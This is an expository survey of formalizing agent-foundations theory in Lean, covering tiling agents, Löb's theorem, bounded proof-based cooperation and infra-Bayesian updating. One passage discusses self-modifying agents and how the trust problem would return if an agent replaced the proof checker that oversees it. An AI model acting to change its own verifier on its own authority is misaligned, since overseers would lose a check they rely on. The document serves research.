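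Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it saw its current situation. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at the start. The tiling proof takes two lines and shows that if utility depends only on outward behavior, any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. Formalizing the proof in Lean would take little work, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because no agent has to trust a separate later decision.

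UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it matters whether the agent can trust its own other choices. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other choice being red, red has the higher expected payoff, even though choosing green both times would be better. Such an agent would have reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases by assumption.

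The main theorem states that, under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. One assumption limits each modification to a single future choice. Another, called Faith in Joint Argmax, requires the agent to value its best future action at least as highly as it would if it had already identified that action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

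Demski and colleagues present all these results as mathematical sketches, and a formalizer would have to fill several gaps. The assumptions nest expected values, so the agent must assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. The proof also conditions on actions that the agent may be certain it won't take. None of the five assumptions gives those actions positive probability, and without that the conditional expectations are undefined. Logical induction supplies probabilities for self-referential sentences, but it can't be used here unmodified, because at any time a logical inductor has prices for a limited list of sentences, and a sentence that recorded all those prices would be too long to be on the list. They describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that addresses this problem, and only conjecture that further conditions would give a satisfactory theorem.

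Another approach changes the logic. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) reads the box as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Standard logics of knowledge include the truth axiom, that whatever an agent knows is true, and positive introspection, that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Positive introspection corresponds to D3. If the language also allows self-reference, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.

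This isn't enough for knowledge. Let φ be the sentence "the agent does not know φ". If the agent knew φ, φ would be true and the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know φ, which is φ itself. Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent knows φ, which is a contradiction. This argument, usually called the knower paradox, never uses positive introspection. Adding a self-referential sentence as an explicit hypothesis would reveal the problem, but mechanizing the theorems as stated would not, because Ahrenbach's safety test only checks whether one ingredient of Löb's proof is missing.

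### Modal and arithmetical versions

There are two levels at which to mechanize results like Löb's theorem. At the modal level, a project assumes that the box obeys the derivability conditions and never defines it. The whole proof is then short:

```lean
theorem loeb {S : Type} (T : S → Prop) (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S)
    (mp : ∀ {a b}, T (imp a b) → T a → T b)
    (chain : ∀ {a b c}, T (imp a b) → T (imp b c) → T (imp a c))
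    (merge : ∀ {a b c}, T (imp a (imp b c)) → T (imp a b) → T (imp a c))
    (D1 : ∀ {a}, T a → T (box a))
    (D2 : ∀ {a b}, T (imp (box (imp a b)) (imp (box a) (box b))))
    (D3 : ∀ {a}, T (imp (box a) (box (box a))))
    {ψ φ : S} (fix₁ : T (imp ψ (imp (box ψ) φ)))
    (fix₂ : T (imp (imp (box ψ) φ) ψ))
    (h : T (imp (box φ) φ)) : T φ := by
  have h3 := mp D2 (D1 fix₁)
  have h4 := chain h3 D2
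  have h5 := merge h4 D3
  have h6 := chain h5 h
  exact mp h6 (D1 (mp fix₂ h6))
```

Here `S` is any type of sentences, `T a` means that the theory proves `a`, and `imp` is implication. The hypotheses `mp`, `chain` and `merge` are ordinary propositional reasoning. The names `h3` to `h6` match the steps in the table above.

GL, the modal logic of provability, takes D2 and Löb's theorem as axioms and D1 as a rule. Its formulas can be tested on diagrams of finitely many points connected by arrows. No point has an arrow to itself, and if arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, another leads directly from x to z. □A is true at a point if A is true at every point its arrows lead to. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every point of every such diagram. For example, GL does not prove □p → p, because at a point with no outgoing arrows, □p is true even if p is false. A team can use these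 diagrams to test a proposed argument about trust before doing any arithmetic.

At the arithmetical level, the project has to define the box as a formula about coded proofs and then derive the three conditions, which is far more work. As Saitou and Noguchi explain, a direct approach to the second incompleteness theorem means working in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. They avoided most of this by showing that the required statements are true in every model of a weak arithmetic. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees that formal proofs of those statements exist.

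*Foundation* now covers both levels. It contains Löb's theorem, the incompleteness theorems, Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and Solovay's completeness theorem. Solovay's theorem connects the levels by showing that GL proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by reading the box as provability. Saitou and Noguchi finished the incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025, without AI-generated code. They later spent about three weeks reorganizing the provability logic code and adding a classification of all provability logics, with Claude writing most of the proofs. Their paper points to a separate repository for this material, so a new project should check which version it is importing.

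Other proof assistants had parts of this earlier. Natarajan Shankar began the mechanization of Gödel's theorems in 1986. Lawrence Paulson's Isabelle proof of the second theorem uses finite sets instead of arithmetic. Janis Bailitis built on it to prove Löb's theorem in Isabelle, and also proved Löb's theorem in Rocq. In HOL Light, Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi mechanized the completeness of GL for the diagrams above. Their work includes an automatic prover for GL formulas, which the Lean library lacks. Saitou and Noguchi also mention Rovira's Agda work on interpretability logic, which studies when one theory can be translated into another. They know of no earlier proof of the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic, and no earlier mechanization of Solovay's theorem.

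Much of the groundwork for the tiling results is therefore in place, but each of the methods above needs something more.

| Target | Already in *Foundation* | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | Löb's theorem | A definition of the agent's rule |
| Weaker successors | A provability formula and its basic properties | The added axioms, and a formula that recognizes them |
| Chain with no bottom | Self-referential formulas with a parameter, second incompleteness theorem | A substitute for ZFC |
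| Parametric polymorphism | Provability for theories in other languages | Arithmetic with the constant κ, and axioms that refer to their own theory |

The chain needs a substitute for ZFC because the library's second incompleteness theorem covers only theories in the language of arithmetic. To extend it to ZFC, Saitou and Noguchi would need to mechanize translations between theories. Peano arithmetic plus axioms stating that it proves no false existence claims would probably suffice, since the argument uses nothing else about ZFC. All four targets look like less work to formalize than the existence theorem for logical inductors, as long as the project covers only the theories and not the agents.

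The modal level is less useful for the chain and for weaker successors, because these methods involve many theories and GL has only one box. Logics with a box for each theory exist, but Saitou and Noguchi say that their library yet lacks tools needed to give these logics an arithmetical meaning, including general reflection principles, which state that what a theory proves is true.

### Whether real systems act on proofs

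A checked tiling theorem would settle whether an agent of a precisely defined kind can keep approving successors while keeping its theory consistent and its goal G intact. It would not establish that G is a good goal. The more common objection is that nobody builds such agents. A language model chooses actions with learned weights rather than by searching for proofs, and people replace models based on test results.

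One reply is that testing may not be reliable enough for a system that modifies itself very often. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goal, a billion changes would corrupt it about a thousand times. Formal proof is the only known method that might make the chance small enough, though it can cover only properties that someone has managed to state.

Some AI systems now act on proofs. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent rewrites its own code, while a program it can't change rechecks every proof the agent submits and ignores the agent's reports of success. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote software that people accepted on the basis of machine-checked proofs, without reviewing the code. The software included a checker for the output of logic solvers, which runs as fast as the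 fastest unverified checker. People still had to trust the specifications, the proof assistants' kernels, the compilers and a few parsers.

These systems avoid the Löbian obstacle because people vouch for the checker and the agents can't replace it. The obstacle would return if an agent could change the checker on its own authority. Suppose an AI system wants to install a faster kernel for Lean. It could prove in Lean that the new kernel accepts only proofs that the rules of Lean's logic allow. But if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the system could not justify its trust in the rules themselves. Nor could it prove in Lean that a kernel with stronger axioms is safe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also finds limits on what agents can do if they must verify a change before making it, using computability theory instead of provability logic.

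For now, proof-based tiling theorems apply most directly to the rare systems that may change their own verifier. The probabilistic results of Demski and colleagues could apply much more widely, but they are further from ready to mechanize. The theorems about theories hold whichever approach succeeds, and would also be useful to logicians who study reflection principles.

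## What mechanizing bounded proof-based cooperation cost and found

Proof-based cooperation has the most detailed record of formalization effort among theories of agents that act on proofs, because Duclaux and colleagues published how much code each part of their project took.

### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two rational players both defect. In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that a program could then cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to another. But even adding a comment to one copy's code makes both programs defect.

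A sturdier program, DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CupodBot(k) runs the same kind of search but cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.

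Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the search limit k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This outcome is hard to guess. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% of whom guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. Two CupodBots, which look friendlier, both defect.

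### The bounded Löb theorem

Let □ₖφ stand for the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this box in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Duclaux and colleagues use the following form. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose a proof system S proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k above some bound. Then for every sufficiently large k, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

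Now let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds one and the program cooperates, so p(k) is true. The program's code is enough for S to prove this implication, □ₖp(k) → p(k), for every k. By the theorem, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols when k is large, so both copies find one and cooperate. The same reasoning with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two CupodBots defect.

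Critch proved that any two programs, even with different code, cooperate with each other if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, provided both have large enough budgets and allow somewhat longer proofs about longer opponents.

The theorem's proof follows Löb's original argument but also counts symbols. It uses a self-referential sentence ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to □_g ψ(k) → p(k), where the budget g grows with k, but much more slowly.

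1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols.
2. S can check that proof, so □_g ψ(k) has a proof as well, of at most E(g) symbols. The function E measures how much longer it takes to verify a proof inside S than to write it down.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k) with roughly g + E(g) symbols. If that is less than k, then p(k) is true by the theorem's assumption.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove □_g ψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k), for all large k at once. This general proof has a fixed length. S writes numbers in binary, so applying the proof to a particular k adds a number of symbols proportional to log k. If g grows faster than log k, then ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols for all large k.
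5. The supposition in step 1 therefore holds for all large k, and p(k) follows.

Step 2, which logicians call bounded inner necessitation, is the bounded form of D3, the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable. Critch treated it as true by the definition of E, and estimated that E should grow linearly, since a computer can check a proof written in a well-designed format in time proportional to the proof's length. Critch and colleagues later listed linear growth among their assumptions about the proof system.

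### Where the 159,000 lines went

Duclaux and colleagues built their version on *Foundation*. Their version has about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. A reader who trusts *Foundation* needs to read only ten definitions, besides the theorems themselves, to know what the project has proved.

| Part | Lines of Lean | Days with commits |
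|---|---|---|
| Proof system, encoding of programs, and a bounded Löb theorem that assumes step 2 | 23,000 | 4 |
| Proof of step 2 | 96,000 | 5 |
| Table of outcomes for 12 programs | 20,000 | 8 |
| Extension to opponents whose code is only partly visible | 14,000 | 2 |
| Reorganization, checks and a reading guide | 6,000 | 5 |

Step 2 takes up 60% of the code. One likely reason is that step 2 is a claim about proof length, so the method Saitou and Noguchi used for the incompleteness theorems is not enough. Checking that a statement is true in every model shows that it has a proof, but not how long the proof is.

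Duclaux and colleagues proved that E(x) is at most a polynomial of degree 16, a weaker bound than linear growth. It is enough because step 2 applies only to proofs of about g symbols, where the budget g can be a small power of log k, and any fixed power of log k eventually falls below k. Ignoring constants, however, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³², so with this bound the argument does not cover smaller budgets. DupocBot may well cooperate with itself at much smaller budgets, but showing this would take a better bound or a different proof.

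The programs would not necessarily have to search through as many symbols as the threshold. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the right proof first, they stop in a fraction of a second. They left open the problem of building two such programs that cooperate on an ordinary computer.

A step that a paper assumes in one sentence can therefore require more code than the rest of the project, though it may not take most of the time. The proof of step 2 has commits on five days, while the table of outcomes, with about a fifth as much code, has commits on eight. Commit days are also a crude measure, and the paper does not report hours of human work or computing costs. A team planning a similar project should still search its source text for phrases like "the system can verify that" and estimate the work each one requires separately.

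It should also decide whether to prove such a step at all. After four days of commits, Duclaux and colleagues had proved a bounded Löb theorem and the cooperation of two DupocBots, both with step 2 as a hypothesis. They could have stopped there and gone on to the outcomes, but they would have risked choosing the wrong hypothesis. If they had copied the linear bound from the earlier papers and it was false for S, every theorem relying on it would have been vacuous. Assuming only some polynomial bound would have been safer and is enough for the Löb argument.

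### A refuted example

Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID(k), which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. In Example 5.3(a), they ask what happens when it meets CooperateBot, which always cooperates. They label the question easy and answer that both cooperate. This sounds right, since nothing DIMCID does can make CooperateBot defect.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". Adding a few symbols to any proof of p gives a proof of "p or q". So if p has a short enough proof, DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true. This implication is the assumption of the bounded Löb theorem, so p is provable and DIMCID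 defects regardless of what the opponent does.

The intuitive answer is wrong because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. If DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is true of any opponent. Critch and colleagues had used the same theorem to show that DIMCID defects against itself, but they missed that it applies to every opponent. The mistake went uncorrected for four years, although someone could have found it on paper. It isn't clear whether Lean helped find it.

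The refutation also answered one of their open questions, about how DupocBot plays against DIMCID. DIMCID always defects when k is large, so no proof of its cooperation exists, and DupocBot defects too.

### A conjecture settled by symmetry

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They explained that although the programs are mirror images, this symmetry doesn't in general prove that they act in opposite ways, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a statement about one action could have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other.

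Duclaux and colleagues designed S so that the exchange does work. S is Peano arithmetic with one extra constant for each action and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. A proof's length is its number of symbols, with every symbol counted equally. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

The remaining technical problem was that sentences in S refer to programs by number. Exchanging the constants doesn't change ordinary numbers, so a sentence about DupocBot would still be about DupocBot afterward. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by naming each program with an expression that reconstructs its number from the two constants. Exchanging the constants in DupocBot's name then turns it into CupodBot's name.

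Swapping the two actions in both players' code therefore reverses each player's choice. When DupocBot plays CupodBot, the swap only turns each program into the other, so their choices must be opposite. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. The theorem holds for S, but the question may still be open for systems without this symmetry.

S cannot prove this theorem. If it could, it would prove that CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k) for every k. That proof would have a fixed length, so for large k DupocBot(k) would find a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates, and would then cooperate too, contradicting the theorem. Lean can prove the theorem because it can show that everything S proves is true, which S cannot show about itself.

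The argument never uses the bounded Löb theorem, so the project's most original result did not depend on the 96,000 lines, although the refutation of Example 5.3(a) did depend on them.

### Nine outcomes that depend on an open question

Twelve programs make 78 pairings, including each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues determined 69 of the outcomes for large k. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed.

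For example, CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is exactly CupodBot. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot should then cooperate too, but only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will. To do so, it must prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails.

Such a proof does not always exist. Suppose every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same budget. Consider a program that looks for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. By the supposition, a proof that it defects would fit within the budget, so the search would have found it, which contradicts the search's failure.

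The nine pairings depend on how briefly S can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols reaches a contradiction. For each n, S can prove this by checking every case, but that takes an enormous number of symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0. If DupocBot could find the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, about n symbols would be enough, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether they are.

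The Lean version therefore has a theorem for both cases. CupodTrollBot cooperates in either case, while DupocBot cooperates if the proof fits the budget and defects otherwise. All nine undecided pairings involve DupocBot or a similar program that needs a proof before it cooperates. One of the nine, that similar program against CupodBot, is another question that Critch and colleagues left open. Mechanizing the theory did not answer it but showed that the difficulty lies in a known problem about proof length.

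### Two smaller projects

The 2014 version of the theory, by Barasz and colleagues, puts no limit on proof length. Its programs, called modal agents, are formulas of provability logic. FairBot, for instance, cooperates exactly when the statement "my opponent cooperates with me" is provable. No computer could run these agents as described, but their outcomes are easy to calculate without searching for proofs.

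The calculation uses a row of points numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. FairBot cooperates at a point if its opponent cooperates at every lower point. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate at point 0 because there are no lower points. Both therefore cooperate at point 1, and likewise at every later point. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates at point 0 and defects at every later point. The outcome of the game is the pair of actions that eventually repeats at every point. Barasz and colleagues had a program that computed this outcome for any two reasonably simple agents.

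ModalAgents, the 2026 Lean project by Berns, mechanizes this theory. It has no proof lengths and no procedure for running the programs, so it avoids most of the work that the bounded project required. It also avoids the nine undecided pairings. An unbounded agent that must prove that a search in Peano arithmetic fails can use a stronger theory that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent, as PrudentBot, designed by Barasz and colleagues, does. In the bounded setting, proof length would still matter in a stronger theory, and the programs would need larger budgets. However, the ModalAgents theorems do not apply directly to any program with a time limit.

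*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers bounded searches, but for only nine programs. People wrote the proofs of its 45 outcomes by hand, and an AI system then proved 40 of them again without help. This suggests adding outcomes takes little work once the underlying library exists. In the larger project, outcomes average about 260 lines per pairing. But all 45 theorems already had proofs, so the test does not show how often the AI system would settle an outcome that nobody had worked out.

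### What this implies for tiling agents

Formalizing the tiling results described above should not require repeating the largest part of this work. Those results put no limit on the length of proofs, and *Foundation* already contains the unbounded form of step 2. A project that stays with the original theories does not need the 96,000 lines.

The 23,000 lines for the proof system and the conditional theorem are a better guide to the size of a tiling project. They include an encoding of programs as numbers and an arithmetical description of what each program does. A tiling project would need something similar to state that a successor takes a particular action. It would not need to measure proof length, so 23,000 lines is probably an overestimate for a simple agent. Results about the theories alone need no programs and might take well under 10,000 lines, though this is a guess from a single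 project. AI-written code can also be much longer than necessary.

Some of the tiling work has no counterpart in this record. Duclaux and colleagues added one simple axiom to Peano arithmetic, whereas parametric polymorphism needs infinitely many axioms that refer to the theory they belong to. The tiling proofs also have their own assumed steps. For example, the argument that one chain of theories proves a falsehood assumes that Peano arithmetic can formalize the reasoning about that chain. Without limits on proof length, a team can probably handle such steps by checking truth in every model, as Saitou and Noguchi did, but it should still list them before estimating the effort.

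The record becomes much more relevant if the agents have limited time to search for proofs, as any real agent would. A parent would then have to reason about what its successor can prove within a budget, and step 2 bounds how much longer the parent's proof must be. The existing code covers only S, so somebody would have to extend it to theories with more axioms, but they would not have to start from scratch. The code would also help with developing a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths throughout, another problem that Critch and colleagues posed.

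## Infra-Bayesianism

Reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem by enlarging an agent's hypothesis class to include the other agents. This approach fails for the physical world, because simulating the world exactly takes far more computation than any agent inside it has. Infra-Bayesianism instead allows hypotheses that describe only part of an environment.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighborhood make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Every hypothesis of an ordinary Bayesian learner must assign probabilities to these splits. If all the hypotheses are wrong, the learner may still become confident in one and act on it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis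 can specify the average total and allow any split. The learner can then estimate the total from experience and choose settings that perform well even under the worst split.

### Worst-case expectation

Suppose all we know about a coin is that its probability of heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With finitely many outcomes, a probability distribution is a list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and a credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of such lists. For this coin, it contains the pairs (p, 1 − p) with p in the given range. The worst-case expectation of a payoff f over a credal set C is

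E_C(f) = the minimum, over all μ in C, of the sum of μ(x)f(x) over all outcomes x.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, which can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A ticket that pays $1 on heads has a worst-case expected value of 40 cents, at p = 0.4, and so does a ticket that pays $1 on tails, at p = 0.6. The two together are worth exactly $1, so worst-case expectations don't add up as ordinary ones do. An agent that can have only one ticket does better by tossing a separate fair coin to choose it, because it then wins with probability 1/2 whatever p is.

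Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change any worst-case values. For example, a set with only the two biases 0.4 and 0.6 gives every payoff the same worst-case value as the whole interval between them, because the expected payoff changes linearly with the bias p and so is lowest at one end.

Many people seem to reason in this way. In the Ellsberg paradox, people are offered bets that pay $100 if they guess the color of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has an unknown mixture. People usually value a bet on the known urn more highly, whichever color wins. No single probability explains this, because the values of the red and black bets on the unknown urn would then add up to $100, so they couldn't both be less than $50. Kosoy's analysis implies that, with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the unknown urn is worth $40, while each bet on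 the known urn is worth $50.

A credal set covers only what the agent does not expect to learn. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two slot machines. One machine's chance of paying could change every round between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always plays the machine with the higher minimum, even if the other one pays more often for a long time. To learn, an agent needs several hypotheses, each with its own credal sets.

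Having several hypotheses also makes worst-case reasoning less conservative than it sounds. An agent's regret on a hypothesis is the gap between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed by knowing that hypothesis from the start. Suppose the coin's true bias is 0.58, so the hypotheses "between 0.4 and 0.6" and "between 0.55 and 0.6" are both true. An agent that knew only the wider range could guarantee 50 cents a round, and one that knew the narrower range could guarantee 55. An agent with low regret on both must therefore earn at least about 55 cents a round. Appel and Kosoy (2025) make this point about such agents in general in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*.

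Caution can still increase regret. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the better of two slot machines sometimes lost the player 1,000 points, but only in "risky" worlds. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The Bayesian agents' hypotheses always included the truth, so this experiment tested the effect of a bad prior, not of a missing hypothesis.

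### A two-stage bet

Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. The newer theory adds a way to learn from observations without abandoning a good plan.

Suppose a fair draw sends the agent to room A or room B, and someone then tosses the coin with p between 0.4 and 0.6. In room B, the agent gets the tails ticket. In room A, it chooses between the heads ticket and 45 cents.

Before the draw, a plan to take the heads ticket is worth p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 50 cents for every p. A plan to take the cash is worth 0.45/2 + (1 − p)/2, which falls to 42.5 cents at p = 0.6. The agent therefore plans to take the ticket.

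Now suppose the draw sends the agent to room A, and it updates its credal set in the obvious way, by conditioning each distribution separately. The draw gives no information about the coin, so p still ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The heads ticket now has a worst-case value of 40 cents, so the agent takes the cash. It has abandoned its plan, although it learned nothing surprising. It had planned to take the heads ticket because that ticket offset the tails ticket in room B, but separate conditioning discards room B. An agent that always behaves this way can guarantee only 42.5 cents.

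The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of room B in the calculation. It uses affine measures, which are pairs (m, b). Here m gives each outcome a nonnegative weight, and the weights need not add up to 1. The offset b is a fixed amount of value, at least 0. The value of a payoff f is the sum of m(x)f(x) plus b, and the agent takes the minimum over a set of such pairs. Let L be the event that the agent observes, and let g be the payoff it would have received outside L. The update changes each pair as follows:

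(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + the sum of m(x)g(x) over all x outside L).

In room A, each p therefore gives weight p/2 to heads and (1 − p)/2 to tails, with an offset of (1 − p)/2 from the tails ticket in room B. The heads ticket is worth 50 cents and the cash 42.5 cents, as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The last step rescales the set so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. Here, it subtracts 0.2 from every offset, then doubles all the weights and offsets. The weights become p and 1 − p, and the offset becomes 0.6 − p. The ticket is now worth 60 cents and the cash 45, so their order is unchanged.

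If the set contains a single probability distribution, there is only one offset, and rescaling removes it and leaves Bayes' rule. With more than one distribution, the result can depend on g, so an agent has to know what it would have received in the branches it did not reach. A Lean definition of updating would need g as an extra argument.

The updated set is an infradistribution but no longer a credal set, because its offsets differ. For finitely many outcomes, an infradistribution is a nonempty, closed, convex set of affine measures that meets three more conditions. Raising the offset of any pair in the set gives another pair in the set, the total weights have an upper bound, and constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1. For infinitely many outcomes, m is a measure and f is a bounded continuous function. If the space of outcomes is not compact, a further condition ensures that f's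 behavior on compact sets almost determines the value assigned to f.

### The correspondence with functionals

An infradistribution determines a functional h, which assigns each payoff its worst-case value. The first theorem to formalize is that certain simple properties characterize these functionals and that each functional comes from exactly one infradistribution. For a finite set of outcomes X, a Lean project could take these properties as the definition:

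```lean
structure Infradistribution (X : Type*) [Fintype X] where
  val : (X → ℝ) → ℝ
  mono : Monotone val
  concave : ConcaveOn ℝ Set.univ val
  lipschitz : ∃ K, LipschitzWith K val
  zero : val 0 = 0
  one : val 1 = 1
```

Here `val f` is the value of the payoff f. Monotone means that raising a payoff never lowers its value. Concave means that the value of a mixture of two payoffs is at least the same mixture of their values, as with the two tickets. The Lipschitz condition limits how fast the value can change as the payoff changes.

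One direction of the proof is easy, because a minimum of affine functions is concave. For the other direction, since h is concave, for any payoff f there is an affine function that equals h at f and is nowhere below it. Its weights cannot be negative, since h never falls when a payoff rises, and its constant cannot be negative, since h(0) = 0. It is therefore an affine measure, and h is the minimum of all these affine measures. Two different infradistributions give different functionals because a hyperplane separates some point of one set from the other set.

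In infinite dimensions, the Hahn–Banach theorem provides the hyperplanes, and the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem turns positive linear functionals into measures. Mathlib has both for compact spaces, and it defines weak convergence, the notion of limit that "closed" refers to here. But Mathlib's finite measures can't be negative, so they don't form a real vector space. A formalizer would have to do the separation argument in the dual space of the continuous functions and then translate the result back to measures.

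### Updating and disintegration

The update rule is simplest for functionals. Write h(f, g) for the value of the payoff that equals f on L and g elsewhere. The updated value of f is then

(h(f, g) − h(0, g)) / (h(1, g) − h(0, g)).

For the heads ticket in room A, this is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6, as before. A formalization should prove that the result is again an infradistribution if the denominator is positive, and that it gives Bayes' rule for a single distribution. It should also prove that updating on two observations in turn, with the same g, equals updating on both at once. These proofs are mostly algebra; for example, in a second update, the constants from the first cancel. The denominator is 0 exactly when nothing that happens inside L can affect the worst-case value. Since Lean defines division by 0 as 0, the definition would still compile, but the theorems would need a positive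 denominator as a hypothesis.

In a general space, the payoff that joins f and g must also be continuous, so L can't be an arbitrary event. This restriction doesn't matter in the most common case, where an agent with finitely many actions and observations updates on the start of an infinite history.

The next target concerns conditional beliefs. An ordinary joint distribution over pairs (x, y) splits into a distribution over x and a Markov kernel, which gives a distribution over y for each x. This is called disintegration, and Mathlib already has it. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes about 10,000 lines of Lean on kernels, their composition and disintegration. In infra-Bayesianism, an infrakernel gives an infradistribution over y for each x.

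However, some infradistributions don't split. If we try to split the joint infradistribution in the two-stage bet into one over rooms and one over coin tosses for each room, the worst case could have a different p in each room. The plan to take the heads ticket would then be worth only 40 cents instead of 50. No other choice of infrakernel fixes this. The split works if we take the coin first, because the draw is fair however the coin lands.

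The infra version of disintegration is therefore a weaker theorem. If an infradistribution splits in a given order, so does its update, and the theorem gives formulas for both parts. An agent with beliefs about a hidden state and about what it would observe in each state can use these formulas to revise its beliefs about the state. Mathlib's disintegration theorem does not help with the proof, because the split is already given. For finite sets, a formalizer can check the formulas by substitution. In general, the updated kernel may lack the uniform Lipschitz bound that the original definition of an infrakernel requires, so the Lean statement would need a second, weaker definition.

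### Learning and regret

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part series of posts, includes a theorem that if a countable class of hypotheses is learnable, and the agent assigns every hypothesis in it a positive prior probability, then policies that minimize the agent's worst-case loss, averaged over this prior, also learn the class. Here, a class is learnable if there is a family of policies whose regret on each hypothesis tends to 0 as the agent becomes more patient.

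The proof is short. For any small ε, some finite set of hypotheses has total prior probability above 1 − ε/2. Some family of policies learns the class, so its regret is eventually below ε/2 on every hypothesis in the set. Regret is at most 1, so the family's average regret over the whole class is eventually below ε. The optimal policies have average regret no higher than this, so their regret on a hypothesis of prior probability w is eventually below ε/w. Since ε is arbitrary, this regret tends to 0.

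Stating the theorem takes more work than proving it, because a policy and an environment together must determine a distribution over infinite histories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which builds such a distribution from a kernel for each step, is already in Mathlib. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) explains that Lean treats (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) as different types, so kernels that compose easily on paper can't be composed directly in Lean. Marion solved this by using kernels that take a history up to one time and return a history up to another. Anyone who formalizes infrakernels over histories will face the same difficulty and could copy this design. To show that optimal policies exist, a project would also have to prove that the worst-case loss depends continuously on the policy.

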